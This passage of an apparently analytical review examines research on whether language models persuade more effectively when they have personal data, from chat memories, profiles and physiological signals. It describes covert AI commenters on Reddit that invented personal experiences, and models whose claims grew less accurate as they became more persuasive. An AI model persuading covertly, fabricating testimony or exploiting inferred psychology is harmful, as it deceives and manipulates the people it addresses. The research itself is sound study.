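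The chats and the questionnaire also gave different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion. For extraversion, the model seems to have ranked people reasonably but scored them at a different overall level than the questionnaire did. The study calls the two methods equivalent for the other three traits, but finding no significant differences among 33 people is weak evidence of equivalence. Participants rated both profiles about equally accurate, at 4 out of 5, but people readily accept general descriptions of themselves, so these ratings don't show that either profile was right.

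Ordinary chats might reveal less, because nobody has designed the questions to bring out personality. Matšenas and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models inferred the same traits from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. But a regular user may write far more over a year than these participants did in one sitting, and some of it will be more candid, such as a request for help with a frightening medical result.

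### Adapting without being told the trait

A system may not need an accurate personality score to adjust how it talks to someone. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) generated 9,000 dialogues about hotel and restaurant bookings, with language models playing users who each had one strong trait, such as extraversion or introversion. They told the booking assistant the user's trait in some dialogues, told it to adapt to whatever it noticed in others, and did neither in the rest.

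Two other models then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the assistant's tone, pace, reassurance and recommendations suited the user. The average was 2.22 when the assistant had no information, 2.70 when it adapted to the conversation and 3.40 when it knew the user's trait. Adapting to the conversation alone therefore produced about 40% of the gain from knowing the trait (0.48 of 1.18 points).

The researchers did not test how often the assistant identified the trait correctly, so the 40% does not measure that. The assistant could have reassured a user who kept asking for reassurance without inferring anything about their personality. The figure also measures how well the replies suited the user, not how persuasive they were. Real people are usually less extreme than a model playing an extravert, so their traits may be harder to detect.

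Results varied widely between traits. For neurotic users, the assistant achieved about three quarters of the possible gain using only the conversation. For introverted users, it barely adapted even when it was given their trait. These users wrote short messages with few clues, and the judges identified their trait no more often than chance. A profile built from chats may reveal much more about people who express their worries and enthusiasm than about quiet people.

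Telling the assistant the user's trait also had drawbacks. When the assistant had the label "disagreeable", two of the three models tended to copy the user's hostile tone. The judges thought disagreeable users would prefer the assistant with no personality information in 68% of comparisons. Overall, they preferred the assistant that adapted to the conversation over the one that had the label, by 52% to 43%. Both were somewhat less truthful than the assistant that did not adapt. If similar problems occur with real users, an assistant that uses a stored label such as "anxious" could give worse replies than one that responds to how the person is writing today.

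### How wrong inferences arise

A common mistake is to treat a request as a fact about the person who made it. In the audit, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked ChatGPT to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer, apparently for fiction, and ChatGPT stored the new job. People also ask chatbots about their friends' illnesses, their clients' debts and the motives of characters in their novels, and a short note can easily leave out who the question was about.

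Connecting a chatbot to other apps creates more ways for it to get a user wrong. Venkatachary lists several errors that Google found in Gemini. It might conclude from a ticket receipt that a user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It might recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it. It can also mistake a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend.

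A system can also give a correct inference too much weight, which Google calls "tunnel vision". A user who likes coffee shops asks for an Australia itinerary and gets one full of coffee shops, or someone with a marathon coming up asks about socks and is shown only running socks. The same could happen to the accountant if the system treated her fear about one career decision as relevant to everything she buys.

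Other entries become false over time. For example, Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Rewriting summaries should help, and tests that OpenAI designed suggest that it does, although many errors remain. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and its recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%.

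Users can correct a mistake if they notice it, but Google admits that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections. Someone who says they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Mistakes about feelings are probably harder to catch than mistakes about food, because they affect the tone of a reply more than its content. Rewriting a summary also only helps if the user says something that reveals what has changed. The accountant may retrain, find that she loves teaching and stop worrying about failure without telling the chatbot.

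## How a model fits an argument to a person

A chatbot can use the same personal fact in several ways. Suppose a man asks one for holiday reading and mentions that he hasn't used his local library for years, because he kept forgetting to return books and the fines added up. He also says that he spends his weekends in a community garden, hates waste, and feels a bit silly about the fines. A chatbot that encourages him to rejoin could use this disclosure in four ways:

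| Use | What it draws on | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answering his stated reason | The fines | The library has stopped charging fines and now renews books automatically. |
| Framing the point in a familiar context | The garden | Borrowing a book is like borrowing a spade from the garden's shed. |
| Matching his values or personality | His dislike of waste | Dozens of people can read one library copy, while most bought books sit on a shelf. |
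| Choosing a tone | His embarrassment | A light, reassuring reply, which adds that librarians see this every day. |

Only the reply about fines addresses his reason for staying away, and it has to be true. The other replies would suit almost any library. Even if the chatbot writes well about gardening, he will still expect to pay fines if this library charges them.

One message can do all four at once. When researchers give a model a profile and tell it to personalize, they often can't tell which of the four produced the effect, although *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) looks specifically at contextualization and warmth. A message can also claim to be personal without using any information about the reader.

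### Answering a person's own reasons

The best evidence on answering the reasons people give for their beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. People often believe the same theory for different reasons. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because they distrust the government will not be persuaded by learning that a horizontal rod held up the flag. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that standard rebuttals fail partly because they don't address the particular evidence that convinced each believer.

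Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with the model that lasted about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model had each participant's written reasons and rating, and instructions to change their mind. The control group discussed an unrelated subject.

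Across two experiments with 2,190 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return towards their old beliefs. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

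These figures measure the total persuasive effect, and nobody knows how much of it came from tailoring, because the control group read no rebuttal. A good general case against each theory, written without knowing the person's reasons, might have worked nearly as well.

### What happened without facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out which part of the conversation mattered. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the experiment. Two of these changed only how the researchers measured belief, and made no clear difference. The other six were:

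| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the standard conversation. The model still had each person's description of their belief, but it used no evidence or arguments. It told people it disagreed, then turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people with theories about 9/11 to think of the victims. Belief fell about a third as much as usual. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* reported no effect without evidence, but the full analysis finds this small one.

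We can't attribute the whole difference to facts, because the instruction also ruled out reasoning and led the model to tell more stories. Each comparison had a good chance of detecting a gap of six or seven points but was too small to detect modest differences, so a warmer manner or a longer reply could still add a point or two.

In all eight versions, the model responded to a theory that the participant had described, so none of them removed the tailoring. Participants who changed their minds often credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims, but people may not know what persuaded them. A better test would show some believers a rebuttal of their theory written by a model that had not read their reasons. Costello and colleagues suggest varying personalization in future work.

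A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, compared a single tailored message with a full conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat about something else. The researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. What people wrote at the start therefore gave the model most of the information it needed.

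If one message can produce most of the persuasive effect, a chatbot with memory that stored the man's complaint about fines could answer it in a later chat or a notification, without asking him anything. But the participants had just explained their reasons in detail, and a stored note such as "dislikes the library" would leave out the reason the model needs to answer.

### When the facts are scarce

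A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of investigations and rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested what happens when a model has much less material. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the event, and the second included 1,042.

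Some participants talked with a chatbot about their suspicions, some read a list of 15 checked facts with sources, and the rest talked about cats and dogs. In both experiments, the chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat. It reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second, so the list worked only slightly better than the unrelated chat.

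This is the closest these studies come to comparing a tailored rebuttal with a generic one. However, the conversation also lasted about seven minutes, and in it the model argued for a conclusion and answered objections, while the list only gave information. Tailoring may explain much of the gap or only a little of it.

After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and argument than it did for older theories. It more often asked people what evidence would support their suspicions, recommended reliable sources, or pointed out that missing information doesn't prove a cover-up. So even without contrary evidence, the model can sometimes answer a person's reason for a belief by showing that the reason is a guess. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the no-facts version of the experiment also ruled out that kind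 of reasoning.

The method still depends on the information available to the model. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model's replies included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. Costello and colleagues also cite work in which the same method increased belief in established conspiracy theories.

### Framing and tone

There is less evidence that putting an argument in a familiar setting helps. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared climate messages written as if by the reader's future child with messages from an unspecified person in the future. The personal connection did not meaningfully increase the letters' impact. The letters increased people's empathic concern, but the study found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

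This was only one set of climate scenarios, and an imagined child may be less familiar than a garden the man visits every weekend. A familiar comparison is also probably most useful when the subject is hard to understand. The man knows how libraries work, so he learns nothing new from comparing a book to a spade. His garden might be a more useful comparison if he were trying to understand compound interest.

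The results for tone are similar. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a model. The researchers varied whether the model had a human-like conversational tone and whether they called it an AI tool or a human expert. Neither made a significant difference. In *Just the Facts*, the model instructed only to inform made much less effort to build rapport but was about as persuasive as the standard one. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on charitable giving in which emotional language, or language that expressed a personality, changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

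Most of this evidence compares the average effects of different tones, not the effect of fitting the tone to each person. A joke about overdue books might relax the embarrassed man but annoy someone who was upset about a debt, and the average effect would be close to zero. Tone may also matter more earlier, when the chatbot is asking for personal information. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, sympathetic chatbots met less resistance to these requests, and a later argument could then address the reasons people gave in their answers.

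### Values, personality and opinions

Teeny and Matz have made the most detailed case for matching messages to people's psychology. Their paper *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) focuses on people's "unique preferences, needs, and motivations". Demographic facts may be too broad to help much. In Kellogg Insight, Teeny gives the example of an advertiser who shows a science-fiction fan a fantasy film trailer, not knowing that the fan can't stand dragons and elves.

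On this view, tailoring should work when it concerns something the person cares about, and do little otherwise. In the library case, the man's dislike of waste gives him a reason to borrow books, but his age doesn't, even if it correlates with what he reads.

The argument affects how we interpret experiments in which tailoring fails. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that demographic tailoring did not make political messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz warned in a published letter against treating this result as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and had already said that their result might be a lower bound.

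This argument could become circular. If researchers decide that people cared about a trait whenever matching worked, and didn't care whenever it failed, no result could count against the argument. In a fair test, researchers would ask people how much a value or trait matters to them, then randomly assign them to matched or unmatched messages. Existing studies test the argument less directly.

Some studies have found that matching a message to a person makes it more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote messages for particular personality traits, political ideologies and moral values. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people, the matched messages were more influential, even though the prompt often did little more than name the trait. But some of that advantage may have arisen because mismatched messages put people off.

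Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested conversations rather than finished messages. They asked 1,000 people to discuss a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The model argued for or against it in an extraverted or introverted style. People rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no effect, and introverts trusted the introverted version less.

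This result partly fits Teeny and Matz's argument, since people probably care more about their opinions than about how extraverted they are. But the experiment gave the model a personality rather than an argument that appeals to someone's personality. An introvert might dislike a quiet chatbot and still respond well to hearing that the library has a silent reading room. People may also rate a model as persuasive just because it agrees with them.

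*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* is more favourable to matching. One of its experiments used language that mirrored either a participant's whole Big Five profile or its exact opposite, which may be a stronger test than matching extraversion alone. However, it measured how much affinity people felt with the AI, and the experiments on charitable giving suggest that such feelings may not carry over to decisions.

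Matching can also backfire, and Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) describe cases of this in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*. Teeny warns that too much personalization can feel invasive. The man might welcome a remark about how many people can share one book, but he might be put off by a reply that began, "Since you hate waste and feel silly about your fines".

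### Which details from a person's history help

Even knowing a person's beliefs and wishes may not be enough to choose the right argument. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, give the example of two people who both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first, but the second needs to hear that someone else will organize the trip.

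A chatbot with a long memory has to find such details among many irrelevant ones. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*. They used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark the comments that change their minds. The average user had hundreds of earlier posts and comments. The researchers trained one model to search this history and another to write a short profile from the results. A third model used the profile to predict whether a comment had changed the user's mind.

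When Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the predictions, the trained profiles raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47, while demographic profiles raised it to only 0.38. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed successes and false alarms. When GPT-4o mini made the predictions, the trained profiles raised the score slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28, while demographic profiles reduced it to 0.08. The results for demographic profiles support Teeny and Matz's doubts about demographics. But the trained profiles' benefit looks smaller on a measure of how well Llama ranked successful comments above unsuccessful ones. That measure rose from 0.65 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

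Earlier posts on the same topic as the new post were often unhelpful, and the least useful records were more likely than the most useful ones to share its topic. In a debate about healthcare, knowing that someone values personal freedom might help more than knowing what they once wrote about hospitals. No type of detail was useful in every case. Information about how a person reasons was associated with better predictions for political value judgments but worse predictions for social and moral ones.

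The most useful records also differed across the three prediction models. Their top-five lists had only about one record in common, and their full rankings were almost unrelated. If certain facts about a person determined what persuades them, the rankings should have been more alike, so the system probably learned in part which records suit a particular model. The system predicted reactions to comments that people had already written, so the study didn't test whether a model with these profiles would write more persuasive ones.

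In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), models wrote arguments to simulated people. Access to the simulated person's profile raised ten models' persuasion scores in debates by 18% on average. The researchers also gave two of the models a profile chosen to be as unlike the real one as possible. DeepSeek's model averaged 4.47 on a nine-point scale with no profile, 4.56 with the wrong one and 5.30 with the right one, across debates, counselling and everyday requests. The accuracy of the profile therefore seems to matter more than simply having one.

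In the debates alone, though, the wrong profile produced about a third of the gain from the right one, perhaps because any profile prompts the model to argue more personally. DeepSeek's average rose to 5.05 when another model guessed the profile from the conversation, although by the researchers' measure the guesses were only slightly closer to the truth than the wrong profiles. A few correct details may be enough, or the measure may miss the details that matter.

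A system could also record what has worked on someone before. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for an insurance sales agent that stores which strategies succeeded with each customer and why, along with the customer's trust and past concessions. It scored better than other memory systems on every measure the researchers used, but the results come from 60 invented customers, whose conversations over ten simulated years were largely written by language models. For the man in the library example, such a system might note that he ignores recommendations but responds to reassurance about cost, which he never disclosed and may not know about himself.

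### Why simulated listeners are weak evidence

Researchers use simulated listeners because they can run thousands of conversations cheaply and without manipulating anyone. But a written profile largely determines how a simulated listener replies, so a persuader with the same profile can anticipate much of what it will say. Real people don't reply from a written profile. Their reasons may be vague or contradictory, and they may react badly to an argument that fits a profile of them perfectly.

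Results also depend heavily on which model plays the listener. In *A Thousand Faces*, the same persuading model, using its most effective method, succeeded in 49% of cases when GPT-5 nano played the listeners, 37% when a DeepSeek model did and 10% when a Qwen model did. The model that judged success also changed, which may explain part of the difference. On three other benchmarks, the same method succeeded in 81% to 100% of cases. None of these figures measures how often the method would succeed with people.

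Simulated listeners also invent facts about themselves. Even when they were given complete backgrounds, about 15% of their statements about their own past or circumstances contradicted the profile or had no support in it. On one older benchmark, the figure was 65%. A persuader could succeed by addressing a reason that the simulated listener had just made up.

Han and colleagues compared their simulated listeners with real ones in a small test. Five people took part in 50 conversations, and so did simulated versions of them. The scores for the two sets of conversations correlated moderately, at 0.45 to 0.50. A language model assigned those scores, so they don't establish whether any of the five people changed their minds. Researchers followed up with the conspiracy believers two months later to see whether the effect had lasted, which isn't possible with simulated listeners.

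Simulations can still suggest what to test. In the camping example, researchers could ask people why they gave up camping, then randomly show each person an offer that solves their own problem, an offer that solves someone else's, or a good general advertisement. Bookings would measure persuasion better than a model's score.

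## Experiments on political and social opinions

Several experiments on political and social issues have measured the tailoring gain with real people. One experiment with 900 people found a large gain. The largest experiment found a gain of less than half a point on a 0–100 scale, and in most of the others the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

In nearly all of the conversations, the model given no personal information in advance could still read what people typed, so the gain measures only the effect of adding that information to an ordinary chat.

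### Debating with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and was randomly assigned to argue for or against the proposal. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to choose persuasive arguments.

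Each debate took about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. People rated their agreement with the proposal from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would defend, and again after the debate. The researchers estimated the odds that a person would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, relative to the odds for people whose opponent was a human without the six facts.

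| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the six facts | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |
| GPT-4 without the facts | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
| GPT-4 with the facts | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |

Only GPT-4 with the facts was clearly more persuasive than an ordinary human opponent. Salvi and colleagues also report that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This percentage is the odds of 1.812 to 1 converted to a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644).

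Both figures compare a machine that has personal information with a human who doesn't, so they combine the effect of the machine with the effect of the information. We can isolate the effect of the information by dividing the odds for GPT-4 with the six facts by the odds for GPT-4 without them. This gives 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or about 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by about 49%. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time.

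The P value for this comparison was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the facts had no effect. It also implies a very wide confidence interval, from almost no gain to more than double the odds. The experiment is decent evidence that the facts helped, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain.

It is also unclear how the facts about opponents helped GPT-4. Its writing was very similar in length, tone and use of analytical language with and without them. If the tailoring worked, it probably did so more through the choice of arguments than through their style. People who received the same six facts were no more persuasive than people who did not, so the facts were only useful to a persuader who could work out how to use them in a few minutes.

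In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal facts about them, people tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had defended. Arguing for a position can make people more committed to it. The gain in this experiment therefore partly reflects debates that backfired in the other groups, which is less likely to happen when someone is just asking a chatbot a question.

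### Whether AI is more persuasive than people

News about persuasive AI is often about whether it persuades better than humans, which is a separate question from whether personal information makes it more persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference between language models and people. The standardized difference was 0.02, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. But the results varied much more between studies than chance would explain. Only one of the 12 estimates, from the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, involved personalization, so the average is almost no evidence of how much tailoring helps.

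The average is also out of date, because the studies used models no newer than Claude 3.7. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against several kinds of human persuader on British policy issues. The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points on a 0–100 scale. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to spend about eight hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

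The researchers traced this advantage to the amount of information the models provided. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A model can therefore be much more persuasive than an expert for reasons that have little to do with personal information about its audience.

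### The largest test of personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and used personal data in three ways. The simplest was to add a person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. They also trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts. In the third method, a separate model used all of this information to choose the candidate reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

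Across the three methods, personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64). The effect without it was 8.5 points, so the data made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

Other changes to the models made a much bigger difference:

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 points |
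| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The effect of choosing among replies was much smaller, at 0.63 points, for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Even so, an operator who wanted to change as many minds as possible would have gained about five times as much from a single instruction to use facts as from giving the model information about each user.

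That instruction produced a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers attribute the difference to "information density", the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.30 more points of persuasion. A newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to emphasize information, and fewer than ten otherwise. The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive, so people were not necessarily responding to better evidence.

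This link between claims and persuasion is a correlation across eight persuasive strategies, and its strength is very uncertain. The strategies that did worse than the basic prompt included moral reframing, which means arguing from the other person's values, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. Both depend on what the person is like. The models may have carried them out badly, or used fewer facts while doing so, but neither result suggests that paying more attention to the individual automatically makes a model more persuasive.

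The number of people in the sample is unclear. The accepted manuscript reports 76,977 participants but more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and gives separate follow-up results for two chats. Some people therefore held more than one conversation, and 76,977 may count responses rather than individuals. Either way, the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out an average gain of even one point under these conditions.

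### Tailored messages on immigration, schools and other issues

Earlier experiments also found no clear gain from tailoring. In Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's tailored messages changed people's opinions, but not significantly more than its untargeted messages did.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments from May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers' personal political views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to persuade each person in one of four ways:

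1. A single generic message.
2. A single message tailored to what the person had reported at the start of the survey.
3. A six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case.
4. A six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model offered no new arguments and helped people find their own reasons to change their minds.

The researchers predicted that each of these methods would be more persuasive than the one before it. But all four moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments had a good chance of detecting a difference of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

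The researchers also had a model summarize the main argument each person received. The wording and presentation differed between the four methods, but the arguments were largely the same. The researchers intended this so that they could vary one thing at a time, but it limits what the result means for tailoring. If tailoring works mainly by finding a different argument for each person, an experiment in which everyone hears much the same argument may show little benefit.

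### The Polish election experiment

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) removed more of the personalization in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They had 2,118 people talk with a model before the first round of Poland's presidential election in May 2025. The model argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, or his rival Karol Nawrocki.

In the standard version, the model was given information on whom the person intended to vote for, how strongly they leaned towards each candidate, how likely they were to vote, and which issue they cared about most, along with their written reasons for caring about it. The non-personalized version had none of this and was instructed not to adapt to anything the person said during the chat, including their questions. It could only briefly acknowledge each message before returning to its general case.

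Two other versions kept the personal information. One had to avoid facts and reasoned arguments, and the other had only minimal instructions on how to persuade. The researchers measured how far apart the pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski models left people on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference:

| Version | Personal information | Gap between the two models' effects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 9.9 points |
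| Non-personalized | No | 8.4 |
| Minimal instructions | Yes | 8.1 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | Yes | 2.2 |

Personalization widened the gap by about 1.6 points. Two models were persuading people in opposite directions, so each gained about 0.8 points, in line with the results from Britain. But the 95% confidence interval for the 1.6-point estimate runs from −2.9 to 6.0, so personalization may have had no effect, or may have helped several times as much as Hackenburg and colleagues found. Removing facts and arguments narrowed the gap by 7.7 points, a change very unlikely to be due to chance.

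The results for vote choice were similar. With the standard, personalized version, people who talked to the pro-Trzaskowski model were 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the pro-Nawrocki model. Without personalization, the figure was about 7.7 points. For Nawrocki, the figures were 6.3 points with personalization and 6.7 without. Personalization made no statistically significant difference for either candidate, and the same was true when the researchers asked about a run-off between the two men.

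The one exception was among Trzaskowski's supporters. The standard pro-Trzaskowski model raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the opposing model, but the non-personalized version had no such effect. The 5.2-point difference between the two effects was statistically significant (P = 0.016). It would matter in a close election, because getting supporters to vote can be as useful as winning over opponents.

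However, personal information is probably not the explanation. The version with minimal instructions also had this information, yet it had an even weaker effect on turnout than the non-personalized version. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the non-personalized model instead did better by 4.5 points, although this could be chance. The standard model may have had an unusually good result with one group of voters.

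Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. This could matter especially for tailoring, because a voter who expects persuasion may notice when the model brings up their favourite issue, while someone who thinks they are getting neutral help may not.

### Tailoring that people did not know about

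Running an experiment without telling the participants avoids this problem but creates an ethical one. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where they posted AI-written comments for several months without revealing the source. For some comments, a model first inferred personal details about the reader, such as age, gender and politics, from that person's earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and strongly objected to it, and the researchers decided not to publish.

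In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as comments by people, but that tailored comments did little better than generic ones. These figures deserve less weight than published ones, since outsiders can't check the full analysis. Some of the AI accounts claimed personal experiences that suited the discussion. Invented experiences could persuade people on their own, so the comparison with human commenters isn't a fair test of the arguments.

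*Sensed but Not Told* describes a much smaller experiment on hidden tailoring that used a very different kind of information. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after each turn. Participants didn't know this until halfway through the session.

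Before they knew, people rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements, compared with 12 of 46 without them. (The researchers left out three conversations in which the person had started out neutral.)

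This looks like a much larger gain than demographic facts produced in the bigger studies. A model that can detect when someone is becoming tense could change its approach at the right moment, which a fixed profile doesn't allow. But with only 24 people, the 95% confidence interval for the change in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, so the effect could be almost nothing or quite large.

The model that received the measurements also had extra instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. Its replies contained fewer questions, and its conversations were shorter. People may have found it more persuasive only because it made firm statements. In an earlier check, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 cases when the model had both the instructions and the measurements, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instructions alone. The measurements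 therefore changed what the model wrote, but it is still unclear whether they made it more persuasive. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the instructions and giving the model another person's heart rate.

### Why the results differ

The experiments vary in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Information supplied in advance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | 49% higher odds of greater agreement |
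| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion, written reasons and, in some versions, nine other facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Lin and colleagues | Voting intentions, most important issue and written reasons | About 0.8 points per model, not significant |
| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | Answers from the start of the survey | No clear gain |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | None (heart rate and pupil size during the chat) | 0.57 points on a seven-point scale |

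Sample size probably explains much of the difference between the two results. By a standard rough conversion, 49% higher odds is a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about five points, or more than ten times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found. But Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups. A gain of 0.43 points would be about 3% higher odds, which is close to the bottom of the range consistent with their data, so the two results are just about compatible. Small experiments also reach statistical significance more easily when chance has inflated the result, so the true gain in the debates was probably smaller than 49%.

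The format of the debates may explain some of the rest. Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so many people were defending a view they didn't hold, and what they typed revealed little about their own reasons. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at each stage. Six facts about a person might help a model more under these conditions than when it can write several pages and its partner is explaining what they really think. This is a guess, and the tailored messages on immigration and schools count somewhat against it, since they were also single messages and showed no clear gain from the extra information.

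Some of the most favourable results come from studies with a different comparison or outcome. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, measured how persuasive people found political ads, not whether the ads changed their minds. One study in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* compared liberal messages with conservative ones but included no neutral message. People rated messages that fitted their ideology as more persuasive. A person one standard deviation more liberal than average would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used the liberal message.

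Ratings can also rise more than opinions do, as they did in the experiment with hidden measurements. One participant thought the model's points were quite valid but already had too strong an opinion to change position.

The kind of information supplied, which Teeny and Matz emphasize, is a less convincing explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied people's own reasons and still gained less than a point. The largest gain from any profile came from six demographic facts. The reasons people type into a survey may be too brief to help much, or information about their values might have worked better than reasons or demographics. The experiments so far don't show that more personal data leads to a larger gain.

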